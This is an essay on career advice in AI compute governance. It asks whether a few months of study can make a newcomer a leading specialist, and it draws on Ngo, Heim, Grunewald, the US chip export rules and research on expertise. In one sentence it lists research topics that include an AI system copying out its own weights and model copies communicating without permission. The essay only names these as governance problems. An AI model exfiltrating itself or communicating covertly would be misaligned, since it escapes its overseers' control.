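# Can a few months of focused study make a leading specialist in a young field of AI governance?

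## What the advice was and who gave it

AI governance is the work of steering how companies and states develop and use artificial intelligence (AI), through laws, technical standards, company policies and international agreements. It is a young field, and in 2023 some branches of it had so few people that several advisers told newcomers they could soon do useful work at the forefront. The branch they mentioned most often was the governance of computing power. Lennart Heim, then a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), made the case for it on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that advises people on careers with a large social benefit. Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, said a newcomer would need six months. 80,000 Hours also published its own career guides. None of these advisers quite said that a few months of focused study can make someone a leading specialist,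 one of the few people whom others in a field turn to on a given topic, though readers could easily take that from their advice.

### Compute and its governance

People in the field shorten "computing power" to "compute". Heim conceded to Wiblin and Harris (2023), in *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era*, that nobody had settled on a real definition. He uses the word for the hardware that companies need to develop and run AI systems. The most important hardware is a class of specialised chips, which descend from the graphics processors in gaming computers and do huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel. The basic unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, such as one addition or division of two numbers. Engineers rate a chip by how many FLOP it performs per second, and they measure the training of an AI system by the total number it took. Erich Grunewald, who wrote 80,000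 Hours' *AI hardware* career review, estimates that a leading system needs thousands of chips running for months, costing tens of millions of dollars.

Compute governance means steering AI development by monitoring, restricting or directing access to those chips. Heim's argument starts from the three things a company needs to build an AI system: data, algorithms and compute. Anyone who gets hold of data or algorithms can copy them, but chips are physical objects, so a government can keep them from someone and an inspector can count how many a company owns. Chips are also easier to control because very few firms can make the best ones. The Dutch company ASML builds the machines, TSMC in Taiwan uses them to make (by Heim's estimate) about 90% of the most advanced chips, and companies such as Nvidia design the chips. A government that wanted to know about every training run above a certain size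 could ask the cloud companies that rent out chips. A run that big might take 5,000 chips for six months, and these companies already know from their billing who has used that many. Sastry, Heim and Belfield (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, write that governments and companies have already started to govern AI through compute. Heim himself noted that counting chips in data centres would achieve little if a new algorithm let people train a powerful system on a phone.

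Much of this work belongs to technical AI governance. *An Overview of Technical AI Governance*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, defines the field as "technical analysis and tools for supporting the effective governance of AI". It includes tests of what an AI model can do, ways to track chips, and methods for checking whether a company or country has kept a promise about its AI systems. In *Day 2 Opening Remarks*, Heim (2025) divided the work into three parts: measuring where AI is heading, working out what policy should follow, and building the mechanisms the policy needs.

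The American export controls on AI chips (government rules on which chips firms may sell to which countries) are a good example of why lawyers and diplomats can't do this alone. In October 2022 the US barred sales to China of chips that were both very fast and able to exchange data with one another at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia kept its chip's speed the same, cut the data exchange rate to about 400 gigabytes per second, and went on selling. Heim guessed that this left Chinese developers with a penalty of 10%, perhaps 30%, when they trained a leading system. He thought an effective rule might need a tenfold penalty or more. Whoever sets such a limit has to understand its policy purpose and know enough about chips to foresee how firms could work around it.

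### What Ngo and Heim told newcomers in 2023

The six-month figure comes from *AGI safety career advice* (Ngo, 2023), an online post from May of that year. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most or all mental work.) Ngo's main advice to anyone entering governance research was to pick one topic and try to become an expert on it. He wrote that he wished for a world expert on applying each of about two dozen topics to making AGI go well, "and no such person exists". He called it "very plausible" that someone with no background in the field could, within six months, write a post or paper that "pushes forward the frontier of our knowledge" on how one of these topics bears on governing AGI.

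His list has 24 entries, in three groups of eight. The first group draws on a paper about monitoring compute by the researcher Yonadav Shavit, which Heim also recommended a month later. It includes on-chip logs that reveal tampering, worldwide tracking of chips, ways to detect data centres, and "proof-of-learning" algorithms, with which a developer could prove what training it had done. The second group is about security. It includes how a company can stop thieves, or an AI system itself, from copying out a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), how to detect copies of a model communicating without permission, and how vulnerable the systems that control nuclear weapons are. The third group is less technical. It includes the biggest gaps in the US export controls on China, which part of the US government is best placed to regulate large training runs, and how AI might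 become a partisan issue.

Ngo promises less than a quick reading suggests. The frontier he means is knowledge of how a topic matters for AGI, which he says nobody had yet mastered for any topic on the list. A newcomer could advance it with a careful paper on what tamper-evident logs would do for an AI treaty, and still know far less about such logs than an ordinary hardware security engineer. Six months is his estimate for producing the post or paper. He wishes for world experts but never estimates how long it takes to become one. He also tells readers that they need not stick with their topic, since what matters at first is having something concrete to investigate.

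His phrase "no background in the field" is also ambiguous. It probably means no background in governance, which would describe both a philosophy graduate and a cryptographer who has never thought about policy. Those two people would get very different things out of six months on proof-of-learning algorithms, a problem in cryptography and machine learning.

Heim gave the career advice near the end of an almost three-hour interview with Wiblin and Harris, released on 22 June 2023. He said that think tanks, governments and the governance teams of AI companies all lacked technical talent. He told listeners to expect "more unsolved problems than solved problems, particularly in such a young field", and not to assume that a neglected question must be unimportant, a mistake he had nearly made about compute. He suggested that working engineers read, pick an open question, and perhaps take a sabbatical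 or a fellowship, a funded placement in which a newcomer does a supervised project. GovAI's fellowships lasted three months. Heim described them as a way to test one's fit and to trade technical knowledge for governance knowledge, and people who didn't like the work could go back to their old jobs.

Heim never says in the interview that months of study make an expert. He comes closest when he tells engineers that they can learn the policy side, as he did, and when he says that for people of any background "there's probably something useful to do within AI governance". When the host, Rob Wiblin, asks what a listener under 30 should study, Heim suggests electrical engineering with a focus on computer engineering. He adds that it is easier to learn the technical side before governance than after it. So for Heim, the months of study mostly follow years of engineering, whereas Ngo's sentence includes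 no condition about the earlier years.

### How few people there were

Both men were describing a very small group. In his review for 80,000 Hours, Grunewald estimated that in mid-2023 the equivalent of about 3 to 12 people working full time were forecasting AI progress with a focus on hardware, and about 10 to 20 were working on other compute governance projects. Spread evenly over Ngo's eight compute topics, the 10 to 20 would come to about two people per topic, but Grunewald's category is a good deal broader than those eight topics.

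The figures are rough. Grunewald, who disclosed that he worked for IAPS, an organisation in the same field, explains in a footnote that he asked some people, counted those he knew of, and applied some uncertainty to the upper bound. He left out support staff and counted only people who focused on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. I think the limit to existential risk matters more than any error in the count.

 

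The count excludes officials who drafted the chip export rules and analysts in the semiconductor industry, unless they shared that focus. Wiblin made a similar point to Heim, saying that the groundwork for the export rules had probably begun years earlier inside government. Heim had since learned that other people had looked into compute before him. Some got stuck, and others went into government and stopped communicating with the outside world. Anyone who joined in 2023 was therefore among the top three dozen or so people in Grunewald's field on arrival, but could rank much lower on a list that included the officials and industry analysts.

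Grunewald thought a single knowledgeable person could add a lot of value, because some aspects of AI hardware had no expert among the people working to reduce existential risk. But he did not expect anyone to gain that knowledge in months. He wrote that the expertise most in demand comes only after some years of studying or working with hardware.

### Later advice on reputation and jobs

The most hopeful claim about reputation comes from *Technical governance*, a 2026 career review by 80,000 Hours. It says that a single substantive, widely read analysis of one technical policy issue "can establish you as a credible voice quickly, even without an extensive CV". The advice is mainly about Washington, where being known for expertise on one issue leads to opportunities. The review doesn't say how many months this takes, and its claim depends heavily on the analysis being widely read, which even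 a careful writer can't guarantee among congressional staff.

Heim commented on drafts of that review, but that does not make him the source of the sentence. He also gave feedback on *AI Governance Needs Technical Work*, an earlier guide to the same kind of career. These advisers read and recommend one another, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among strangers would be.

The boldest claim about jobs comes from Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, who spoke on its podcast in May 2026 under the heading "How to break into AI safety in three months". Todd said that many people had made dramatic career changes within months. He said they tend to start with a crash course in the main problems, forecasts and organisations. They then settle on a broad kind of work, talk to as many people in it as they can, and ask what would give them the best chance of getting a job three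 months later. After that, they apply widely, to fellowships as well as jobs, and use any spare time to produce work they can show. Todd's examples of useful people include lawyers, historians and organisation-builders, so many of these jobs would not require a specialist in compute. He also warned that many of the jobs are very competitive, and that people who get no offers may need to spend a year or two building a skill elsewhere.

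Employers partly support him. For 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025), Todd and a colleague heard from 38 people running AI safety organisations. Several recommended the same short courses and fellowships as preparation, including GovAI's. In *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For*, Conor told newsletter readers that they don't need "10+ years or a niche skill set" to contribute. This is encouraging for applicants, but specialists are more or less defined by having a niche skill set.

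### Depth, rank, recognition and employment

Ngo was writing about advancing a topic, the 2026 reviewers about becoming known, and Todd about getting hired. A newcomer might spend six months on tamper-evident logs for AI chips and publish a good paper. Her depth of knowledge is how much she knows about the subject, and an engineer with ten years in chip security would have much more of it. Her rank in the field is how much she knows compared with the others who work on the same topic. If nobody else has applied such logs to AI, she ranks first, and would even if her paper were mediocre. Her rank could also fall while she kept learning, if better-prepared people arrived.

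Recognition depends on other people. The researchers who went into government may have known more about compute than anyone who was publishing, but outsiders couldn't consult them. Employment depends on other factors, such as how many vacancies there are and who else applies. Some US government posts require citizenship and a security clearance, as 80,000 Hours points out, so a researcher who isn't a US citizen might be ineligible even if she had written the best paper on chip logs.

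To be a leading specialist, she would need both rank and recognition, with enough depth to answer officials' questions correctly. No adviser said how many months this would take. In a field of twenty people, one good paper might bring the rank and some of the recognition. The depth she needs depends on what officials ask, which varies greatly across the topics on Ngo's list. Working out which US agency should regulate training runs takes different preparation from designing a log that a hostile state's engineers cannot alter.

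## The case that months can be enough

People who think months can be enough argue that so few people worked on any one topic in compute governance in 2023 that a modest amount of work could take a newcomer most of the way to being a leading specialist in it. None of them thinks six months of study will teach a newcomer as much about chips as a chip engineer knows.

Ngo makes the general argument in *AGI safety career advice*. He writes that when something that looks useful isn't happening, the reason is usually that "nobody's gotten around to it yet", and that the people who solve such problems are mostly those who notice them and are willing to try. He also set a low bar for expertise. He left the lessons of nuclear arms control off his list of topics without an expert because a researcher named Baker had already written one good paper on them.

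### Half a year's work in a small field

Grunewald estimated for 80,000 Hours that there were 10 to 20 full-time workers outside forecasting, or 1.25 to 2.5 for each of the eight compute topics on Ngo's list. If they had all worked for a year, each topic would have received an average of 1.25 to 2.5 person-years of work. A newcomer who spent six months on one topic would add half a person-year, or about 20% to 40% of the field's previous work on it.

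That compares her with the whole group, but her rank depends on how she compares with each individual. Suppose each specialist works on a single topic. By the time the newcomer finishes, the very few who work on hers have each put in 18 months to her six, so she comes second, third or fourth. Now suppose each specialist divides the week evenly among four topics. Then five to ten people know something about hers, but each has spent only a quarter of 18 months on it, or four and a half months. She has spent six, so she comes first. I think the second version is the better argument, because it explains why the advisers insist on a single topic. A newcomer who concentrates on one can beat better-qualified people whose attention is divided.

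The calculation depends on some generous assumptions. It treats the specialists as evenly spread across topics, which they surely weren't. The uneven spread can help a newcomer, who can choose a topic nobody is working on and be its leading specialist from the first day. The calculation also treats everyone as learning at the same rate and counts only hours spent on the topic itself. In practice, a specialist with years of work on neighbouring topics will learn a new one faster than a beginner, and a cryptographer will learn proof-of-learning algorithms faster than either.

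Most importantly, the sum, like Grunewald's count, ignores most experts in industry and government. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hundred engineers at chip companies have each spent five years on tamper-resistant hardware. Together they have spent 500 person-years, a thousand times what the newcomer has spent, and she drops from first place to 101st on the subject of tamper-evident logs. A commenter on Ngo's post raised the same problem about stopping the theft of model weights, asking whether Ngo was claiming that someone could become a "world expert" on that without becoming an expert in information security more generally.

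Ngo would presumably answer that the hundred engineers have never thought about AGI. The sociologist Harry Collins, who has spent decades studying how physicists work, offers some support. In Boing Boing's *The scientist who studies scientists* (2011), he compares scientific specialities to crevasses because they are very narrow, and says a scientist who steps outside one is no better off than anyone else. An engineer who can design a log that reveals tampering may have no idea what an arms inspector would want it to record. But the engineer could also learn that in a few months and would then know both halves of the subject, so the newcomer's lead is safe only while the engineers stay out of the field.

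### Why the gaps stayed open

They did stay away for years, which is odd if the topics were as important as the advisers thought. Heim was puzzled too. He told Wiblin and Harris that when he asked people why nobody was working on compute, they asked whether he would like to. Wiblin was less surprised. He said that a few years earlier, a few dozen people at best had worried about the long-term governance of AI, and he thought it unlikely that one of them would both know about hardware and have the energy to start a research programme.

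Wiblin added that the few who saw early on that compute would matter mostly worked on algorithms, so they weren't equipped to do much about it. People with the right knowledge were in other jobs. Hernandez, who had co-written OpenAI's analyses of compute trends, said in an earlier 80,000 Hours interview (*Danny Hernandez on forecasting and the drivers of AI progress*) that he would most like to see hardware progress forecast by someone who had built chips for a while. He hadn't yet seen anyone with that background working in policy.

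Anyone who did want the job had trouble finding an employer. Heim said he was too technical for scholars of international relations and too political for engineers, and that no mainstream think tank treated compute as a field of work. In an earlier series of posts, *Transformative AI and Compute*, he also suggested that a shortage of data might explain why so little research existed, since researchers first had to build their own datasets. This is fairly good news for a newcomer, because compiling a dataset takes patience more than seniority.

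Heim said that none of his predecessors had finished a project on compute. Some had left for government, which supports the case that months can be enough, because it means that experts leave the public field about as soon as they become useful. But others had got stuck, so some of these topics may have been open because they were hard, and a newcomer with six months might get stuck in the same place.

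Wiblin's own explanation was that older people are already busy with other problems. At 20 he had wondered why 50-year-olds weren't working on some obviously important problem, and he later realised that they were fully occupied with the ones they had chosen 30 years before. He thought officials have the same difficulty, because this year's problems leave them no time for those five or ten years off. Heim agreed, and he hadn't found time himself to write down a list of open research questions he had in his head. He asked listeners to hold him to publishing it within two months.

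Two years later, Heim still thought the gaps were there. In May 2025 he told a conference on technical AI governance in Washington that "there is no efficient market here". In an efficient market, traders have already bought every bargain, so anyone who spots one should assume they have made a mistake. Heim meant that in policy a huge problem can have nobody working on it, and a person who turns up with the right analysis can change what happens. His friend Thomas Hochman, an energy specialist who wrote the Foundation for American Innovation's *One Year in DC* (2025) exactly a year after leaving college, shared this view. Hochman acknowledged that he also had good timing. Within months of his arrival, Republicans controlled the White House and both houses of Congress, and ideas he cared about suddenly had a chance.

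Heim's evidence was the reaction to DeepSeek, a Chinese company that had reported training a strong model on only about 2,000 chips. Many people in Washington concluded that compute no longer mattered and that the export controls were pointless. Heim thought the result had been fairly predictable and the conclusion was wrong, and he took the panic as a sign that "there are not that many adults in the room". He admitted that he might be biased because compute is his subject. He was also giving a speech meant to encourage an audience of 200 to 300 people. The field was not quite empty, since some experts, including Heim, understood the DeepSeek result, but too few of them had explained such things to officials beforehand. Heim could tell that the panic was mistaken because he had been measuring compute trends for years.

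### How much a translator has to know

If the field is short of people who can explain, a newcomer may not need to know as much as an engineer. Heim told Wiblin that a good part of his job had been "literally translation work". He talks to engineers, works out what their answers mean for governance, and explains this to policy people. He said that engineers often spend their whole working lives on one component, so nobody sees the entire system. An export rule requires someone who can trace how a chip's specifications affect competition between the US and China.

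There seems to be demand for people who understand both technology and policy. *Trading startups for statutes* (2026), a newspaper column, describes TechCongress, a non-profit that has placed 140 technologists in congressional offices. Its founder, Travis Moore, had worked for a member of the House and found himself "increasingly underwater" whenever a technology question came up. However, the people TechCongress places are already experts in technology and only have to learn policy, while a newcomer without a technical background would have to learn both.

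A translator needs what Harry Collins and Robert Evans (2015), in *Expertise Revisited I*, call interactional expertise. This is the ability to talk with specialists in their own terms, and to make sound technical judgements in conversation, without being able to do their work. People who can do the work have contributory expertise. Interactional expertise is common and respectable. *Experiments with interactional expertise* (Collins, Evans and colleagues, 2006) describes it as the medium in which review committees and interdisciplinary projects communicate.

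Collins's own case shows how far it can go. He spent years among physicists trying to detect gravitational waves, tiny ripples in space and time, and in 2000 he argued with Barry Barish, who directed the LIGO detector project. Barish said his team had cut the noise in a 40-metre prototype far enough that the four-kilometre detector would reach its target just by being longer. Collins asked whether the prototype had been running with "power recycling", which the big detector would need, and it had not. Barish conceded that the change might bring in new noise, though only of a kind he considered tedious and not fundamental. An arms control official would want someone who could ask a chip designer that sort of question.

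Later Collins took a written test, answering as if he were a physicist, and real physicists had a hard time telling him from one of their own. He told Scientific American's *Scientists Know Better Than You* that the organisers allowed no mathematical questions. Some of the other questions frightened him, he said, but he found he could work out the answers.

He passed that test after nearly a decade. Collins and Evans give no fixed period for acquiring interactional expertise, but they suggest judging a claim to it partly by how long the person has spent talking with the specialists. Their examples for researchers run from one or two years for an ordinary fieldworker to ten for Collins, all longer than six months. They also warn against a "lite" version, in which people claim the expertise because they have strong views and have read a lot. One of their tests is whether someone knows, without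 being told, which publications the specialists take seriously. In 1996 the physicist Joseph Weber published a paper linking his claimed detections of gravitational waves to bursts of gamma rays. The physicists Collins was studying ignored it, which someone who had only read the literature could not have known.

These figures suggest that half a year is too short for a complete beginner, especially one who studies alone. It looks more reasonable for an engineer who already knows the technical language and needs to learn the governance side. Collins and Evans allow for degrees of interactional expertise, and learning to talk about one kind of chip log is a smaller job than learning to talk about gravitational-wave physics. Six months of daily conversation with the right people might be enough for a topic that narrow, though nobody seems to have tested this.

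### Where extra knowledge stops helping

A different kind of evidence comes from political forecasting, where experts seem to gain surprisingly little from knowing more. The psychologist Philip Tetlock recruited 284 people who, according to the Journal of Accountancy, made their living by commenting or advising on political and economic trends. *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* (Epstein, 2019) reports that they had more than 12 years' experience on average. For each question, Tetlock typically offered three outcomes and asked how likely each was. He collected 82,361 estimates over about 20 years, enough to separate skill from luck, and checked them against what happened.

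The specialists forecast no better in their own fields than "dilettantes", Tetlock's term for people forecasting outside their speciality. Menand's *Everybody's an Expert* quotes his conclusion: "We reach the point of diminishing marginal predictive returns for knowledge disconcertingly quickly." Tetlock saw no reason to think that leading political scientists read emerging situations any better than attentive readers of the *New York Times*. How people thought mattered more. Cato Unbound recounts that the forecasters with some real insight drew on many ideas and were happy to say "maybe", while those who relied on one big idea did worse.

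Tetlock's finding carries over only in part. If it carried over fully, a careful newcomer could catch up with the specialists within months, because their extra years would be worth very little. But CXO Advisory, an investment research site, points out that Tetlock's dilettantes were still sophisticated professionals, and that the experts did beat undergraduates. So the returns to study fall off somewhere between the level of a student and that of a well-informed professional, and Tetlock's comparison doesn't show whether someone can reach that point in six months. Matching the experts is also a low standard, since the average forecaster barely beat random guessing.

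The bigger limit is that Tetlock tested forecasts. Two of the questions on Ngo's list are close to what he studied: how political debate about AI might polarise, and which uses of AI society will react to most strongly. On those, a specialist with 12 years' experience may have little advantage over a bright newcomer who reads widely and stays unsure of her conclusions. Expertise helps more with a proof-of-learning algorithm, because a cheating developer either can or can't fool it, and someone who knows more cryptography is more likely to find a flaw. Most of Ngo's compute topics are like this.

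### Ngo's method

Ngo's advice for the six months fits the argument from small numbers fairly closely. The newcomer is to pick one concrete topic, which limits the number of rivals, and to write about it as well as read, because Ngo thinks people learn a topic better that way. Writing also gives other people something to correct, which is the closest someone working alone can get to the conversations that Collins and Evans consider essential.

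He also wants her to prefer proposals to analysis. He writes that people could spend the rest of their lives analysing what affects AGI governance, while concrete mechanisms are scarce. By his rough numbers, a very successful model of some big question might raise his confidence in a proposal from 25% to 75%, a factor of three, whereas one plan could be ten or a hundred times as effective as another. So he ranks plans first, insights second and models last. He tells newcomers not to worry much about political feasibility in early drafts, since much that is impossible now may become possible as AI advances, and somebody needs to have a proposal ready when that happens.

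Ngo expects the researcher to gain a wider knowledge of the field later, as work on her topic leads her to neighbouring ones, perhaps with the help of an introductory course. Eventually she can do what he calls strategy research, on questions with much wider implications. He thinks starting with strategy research is a bad plan, because it goes much better when the researcher already has detailed expertise.

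The most doubtful part of Ngo's ranking is the low place he gives to models. He lists compute projections among the quantitative work that has never substantially changed his mind about which governance proposals are best. But Heim told the 2025 conference that all his work started when he looked at how much compute developers used to train AI systems and saw that it was doubling every six months. A newcomer who followed Ngo's ranking strictly might skip the kind of measurement that got Heim started.

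## The case that real expertise takes years

Grunewald, who counted the people working in the field for 80,000 Hours, writes in his AI hardware review for the organisation that the hardware expertise governance most needs takes "some years" to gain, even with a shortage of people. This includes subjects like chip design, hardware security, cryptography and semiconductor manufacturing. He accepts that someone who mainly works on other governance topics can pick up some knowledge of chips, but not this expertise. Chip companies typically want a degree in computer engineering, and he suggests that a master's may help too. He tells readers with no background at all that it's unclear whether they should focus on hardware. The organisation's 2026 review is more encouraging, but it is about getting useful jobs, many of which need much less depth.

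Heim's advice to learn the technical side first and governance second also suggests that expertise takes years. He told Wiblin and Harris that when he writes policy, he needs to know how many chips a training run uses, how they are connected and how much energy they draw. Much of this is confidential, so he would love to recruit someone who has worked inside an AI company. He also told listeners not to get too attached to specific knowledge, because what carries over is the way engineers solve problems. A newcomer probably can't learn to think like an engineer in six months, even if that is enough time to read up on one chip.

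Security is a good example. Heim said policymakers "just always love hardware" and assume that a safeguard built into a chip will work. He has to tell them that most hardware isn't secure, and that Apple needed years to make the iPhone as safe as it is. Engineers have a rule against inventing their own cryptography, and Heim would apply it to chips by using existing mechanisms wherever possible. A newcomer who spends six months on tamper-evident logs might easily design a new one, which an experienced engineer would tell her not to do. Talking to one for an hour in the first week would prevent this mistake. She could then work on what an arms inspector needs from the log and leave the cryptography to people who know it.

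### What the 2022 chip rule missed

The chip that Nvidia altered for China shows how much a missing detail can matter, and 80,000 Hours uses it to argue that policy needs more technical people. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), a rule from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, restricted only chips that reached both 600 gigabytes per second of data exchange and a computing score of 4,800. The score is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. A chip that does 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers scores 300 × 16, or 4,800.

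Nvidia's A100 met both conditions. The *A100 datasheet* lists a data exchange rate of exactly 600 gigabytes per second and a peak speed of 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives a score of 4,992. Nvidia made the A800 for China. The *A800 40GB Active datasheet*, which covers one version of that chip, lists practically the same peak speed but a data exchange rate of 400 gigabytes per second. So the A800 also scored over 4,800, and Nvidia could sell it only because the rule required both conditions. Heim pointed out that a company could keep raising a chip's computing speed indefinitely, as long as it kept the data exchange rate low.

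Nvidia had some warning of the rule. On 26 August, six weeks earlier, officials told the company about a similar two-part test, according to its filing to investors, reproduced in Shacknews' *NVIDIA (NVDA) exports to China have new U.S. government-imposed license requirements*. A month after the rule, Lee (2022) reported in *Nvidia offers new advanced chip for China that meets U.S. export controls* that Chinese sellers were already advertising the A800. Nvidia also altered its newer H100, according to Fortune (2023).

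People disagreed about how much the slower link mattered. Wayne Lam, an analyst whom Lee consulted, called it a clear downgrade for data centres that use thousands of chips together. Heim thought Chinese developers who cared about AI would accept the penalty. A year later the government adopted something like Heim's view. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), officials wrote that some chips outside the first rule were "nearly comparable" for training AI models. They removed the data exchange rate from the thresholds, so a score of 4,800 was enough on its own to restrict a chip, and this covered the A800. To stop buyers from replacing one big chip with several small ones, they also restricted chips scoring 1,600 or more if their performance density, roughly the score divided by the chip's area, reached 5.92. The revision was still slightly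 inconsistent, because officials wrote in one reply to a public comment that they had kept the data exchange rate, though the new thresholds don't mention it.

It is unclear whether deeper expertise would have prevented the mistake. Spotting the gap takes little expertise, since anyone who notices the "and" between the two conditions can see that a seller needs to fail only one of them to avoid the rule. Judging whether the gap matters requires knowing how much a large training run depends on the link. The Bureau of Industry and Security says it consulted its technical advisory committees before the 2022 rule but had to act fast, and it took public comments only afterwards. It argued that six months' notice would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile. By this account, the officials lacked time more than knowledge, though an agency defending its own rule would be inclined to say so.

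One commenter wrote that the bureau didn't seem ready, soon after publication, to advise the public on its own rule. Another thought there was a lot about commercial technology that the government didn't fully understand. They had a point, because the computing score relied on the word "operations", which the industry doesn't define consistently. The bureau conceded that the calculation was ambiguous and worked out a clearer one with its technical advisers.

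Heim explained that the "and" also had a purpose, because a limit on computing speed alone would hit gaming chips and, in five years' time, a MacBook. The 2023 solution was partly a legal one, and another decade of chip design probably wouldn't have led anyone to it. Chips that companies don't design or market for data centres are exempt if they score below 4,800. Above that, a company can notify the bureau of a planned sale to China and wait 25 days for an answer.

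So the case supports giving a rule more time and more kinds of reviewer, but it is weaker evidence that each reviewer needs many years of expertise. A newcomer could have found the "and" in an afternoon. She couldn't have told officials whether the penalty was 10% or tenfold, but she could have asked someone who trains large models and sent in the answer. The bureau received only 43 relevant comments on the 2022 rule, and it changed several provisions in response.

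### DeepSeek and two numbers

The reaction to DeepSeek in early 2025 shows how knowing a little can mislead people. Some wrongly concluded that compute no longer mattered. Heim doesn't name them, but he describes how they could have reached that conclusion by comparing DeepSeek's 2,000 chips with the 100,000 they remembered Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, talking about. Someone who had heard neither number wouldn't have made this mistake.

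Heim had explained what was missing two years earlier, in the interview with Wiblin and Harris. More efficient algorithms let people with few chips do what used to take many, which he called the access effect. They also let the companies with the most chips get more out of them, which he called the performance effect. A strong model trained cheaply is evidence of the first effect, and people who forget the second will conclude that big clusters have lost their value. He had also said that the export controls would work slowly, because Chinese companies kept the chips they already had and would fall behind only as chips improved and training runs grew. DeepSeek reported that its chips were H800s, the version of the H100 that Nvidia had altered for China, so its success was partly due to the gap in the 2022 rule.

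Readers can check this argument about the two effects without trusting Heim, who has a stake in it. But it doesn't remove the weakness he conceded in 2023, that chip controls would achieve little once a powerful system needed only a few chips. Wiblin suggested then that this might be only five or ten years away. The people who panicked over DeepSeek may have been roughly right about the direction, even if they were wrong about 2025.

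A specialist would have known about both effects, and so would a newcomer after a few weeks of the right reading. But the newcomer would lack the confidence and standing to point them out while everyone else was panicking.

### Hours of practice

Psychologists who study expertise have mostly looked at fields that are much older and more crowded than AI governance. In *The Role of Deliberate Practice in the Acquisition of Expert Performance* (1993), Ericsson, Krampe and Tesch-Römer compared three groups of ten violin students in West Berlin: the best, the good, and those training to be music teachers. By their own estimates, the best students had practised alone for an average of 7,410 hours by the age of 18, the good for 5,301 and the future teachers for 3,420. Six months of 40-hour weeks comes to 1,040 hours, about a seventh of the top group's total. Much of an ordinary working week also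 wouldn't count as deliberate practice, which means effortful work on one's specific weaknesses.

The comparison is weaker evidence against a few months of study than it looks. Young violinists compete with thousands of others who also started as small children, which is partly why a high rank took 7,410 hours of practice. A high rank presumably takes far fewer hours in a field of twenty people. The study also can't show that practice caused all of the difference, since doing well may have led some students to practise more.

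In *Deliberate Practice and Performance in Music, Games, Sports, Education, and Professions*, Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald (2014) pooled 88 studies and found smaller effects of practice than Ericsson's theory had led people to expect. Practice accounted for about a quarter of the variation in performance in games, about a fifth in music and sport, around 4 or 5% in education, and 1% or less in the professions. The low figure for the professions may encourage newcomers, and it fits with Tetlock's results on forecasting, but it comes from comparing people who have nearly all had basic training, so it can't show how someone without that training would do. It's also harder to say what counts as practice for a policy analyst than for a violinist. The result is mainly evidence against the idea that a colleague with 20 years' experience must be much better than one with ten.

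### Why beginners misjudge themselves

A newcomer could make up for a lack of depth by stating clearly how unsure she is, but people seem to be bad at this just after they have learned a little. For *Overconfidence Among Beginners* (2018), Sanchez and Dunning had volunteers learn to diagnose invented "zombie diseases" from symptoms, with feedback as they went along. The volunteers weren't overconfident at the start. After a few cases they formed theories about which symptoms mattered, and their confidence rose much faster than their accuracy, a surge the researchers called a "beginner's bubble". Later cases exposed flaws in those theories, and confidence levelled off for a while as accuracy slowly improved. The researchers found a similar pattern in surveys of financial knowledge, where young adults' opinion of their own knowledge rose faster than the knowledge itself.

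Overconfidence is probably a bigger problem for someone advising on export controls than for the volunteers diagnosing zombies, who soon found out when they were wrong. An adviser who recommends a chip threshold may wait a year to find out, or never learn whether another threshold would have worked better. Stating her uncertainty is a weak safeguard, because overconfidence also affects her sense of how unsure she should be. It would help more to write down predictions that others can check, and to ask an engineer which sentence in the draft is most likely to be wrong.

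### Judging outside one's field

The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne raises a related objection in *Epistemic Trespassing* (2019). A trespasser is someone competent in one field who passes judgement in another where they lack competence. Linus Pauling, for example, had won Nobel prizes for chemistry and peace, and went on to promote large doses of vitamin C on evidence that convinced few medical researchers. The danger is that people remain as confident in the new field as they were in their own, without the skills that justified that confidence. Strictly, this warning applies to a cryptographer who takes up arms control, not to a complete beginner, who has no expertise in another field.

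Ballantyne also discusses hybrid questions, which nobody can answer well from within a single field. Nearly every question in compute governance is a hybrid. Whoever sets an export threshold needs to know about chips, AI training, trade law and Chinese industrial policy, and hardly anyone knows all four. Heim told Wiblin and Harris that he was "definitely not a China expert" and had been drawn into the subject only because the controls were about chips. Veterans trespass too, so a rule against trespassing would exclude them along with newcomers.

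People from different fields can get round the problem by working together. Heim also recommends this, telling engineers they are "never alone" and describing how much he enjoys working with lawyers and people who study treaties. Interactional expertise helps, since a team member has to know which colleague to ask and whether the answer makes sense. But working in a team also changes the original claim. If a newcomer's paper is reliable because a hardware engineer and a trade lawyer corrected it, officials with a follow-up question may be better off calling the engineer or the lawyer.

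### Harm, wasted work and the one-month limit

Bad advice can do harm, and 80,000 Hours lists several ways this might happen in a condensed version of its AI governance career review. Well-meaning people might push for one policy at the expense of a better one, or get a policy adopted that backfires. They might talk about AI risks in a way that raises tensions between countries, set precedents that dangerous people later exploit, or hold back technology that would have done a lot of good. They might also give the impression that a risk is under control when it isn't. Anyone who took the 2022 chip rule as proof that China could no longer buy good training chips would have made that last mistake.

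Grunewald also lists some harms specific to hardware. Limits on who can buy compute may concentrate power or worsen relations between states. A system for monitoring chips might invade privacy, and bad actors could exploit it. Research on hardware could also make chips cheaper and speed up AI.

The argument from small numbers has a serious problem, because if almost nobody else works on a topic, almost nobody will notice a newcomer's errors. A weak paper on chip logs would attract rebuttals in a crowded field, but in an empty one a congressional aide might treat it as the state of the art. 80,000 Hours advises people to match projects to their abilities and avoid actions that are hard to reverse. A beginner can fairly safely publish a paper that sets out three options and the measurements that would decide between them. Drafting a clause for a bill is riskier, because Congress may take years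 to correct a bad clause.

Wasted work is probably more common than harm. Several experts told 80,000 Hours that a lot of AI governance research may prove useless, and the organisation recommends asking both policy practitioners and technical experts what would be worth doing. It says an independent project can make sense "for maybe a month or a bit longer", but that going much longer is unlikely to be a good idea without meaningful funding or really encouraging feedback from people in the field. It adds that some people contribute most as part of a team.

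Ngo's six months is several times that limit, but a newcomer could follow both by spending the first month on one narrow question, sending a short draft to the few people who know the topic, and carrying on only if some of them think it's useful. Getting them to read it is hard. Heim was too busy in 2023 to write down his own list of open questions, and a stranger's draft about chip logs might sit in his inbox for more than a month.

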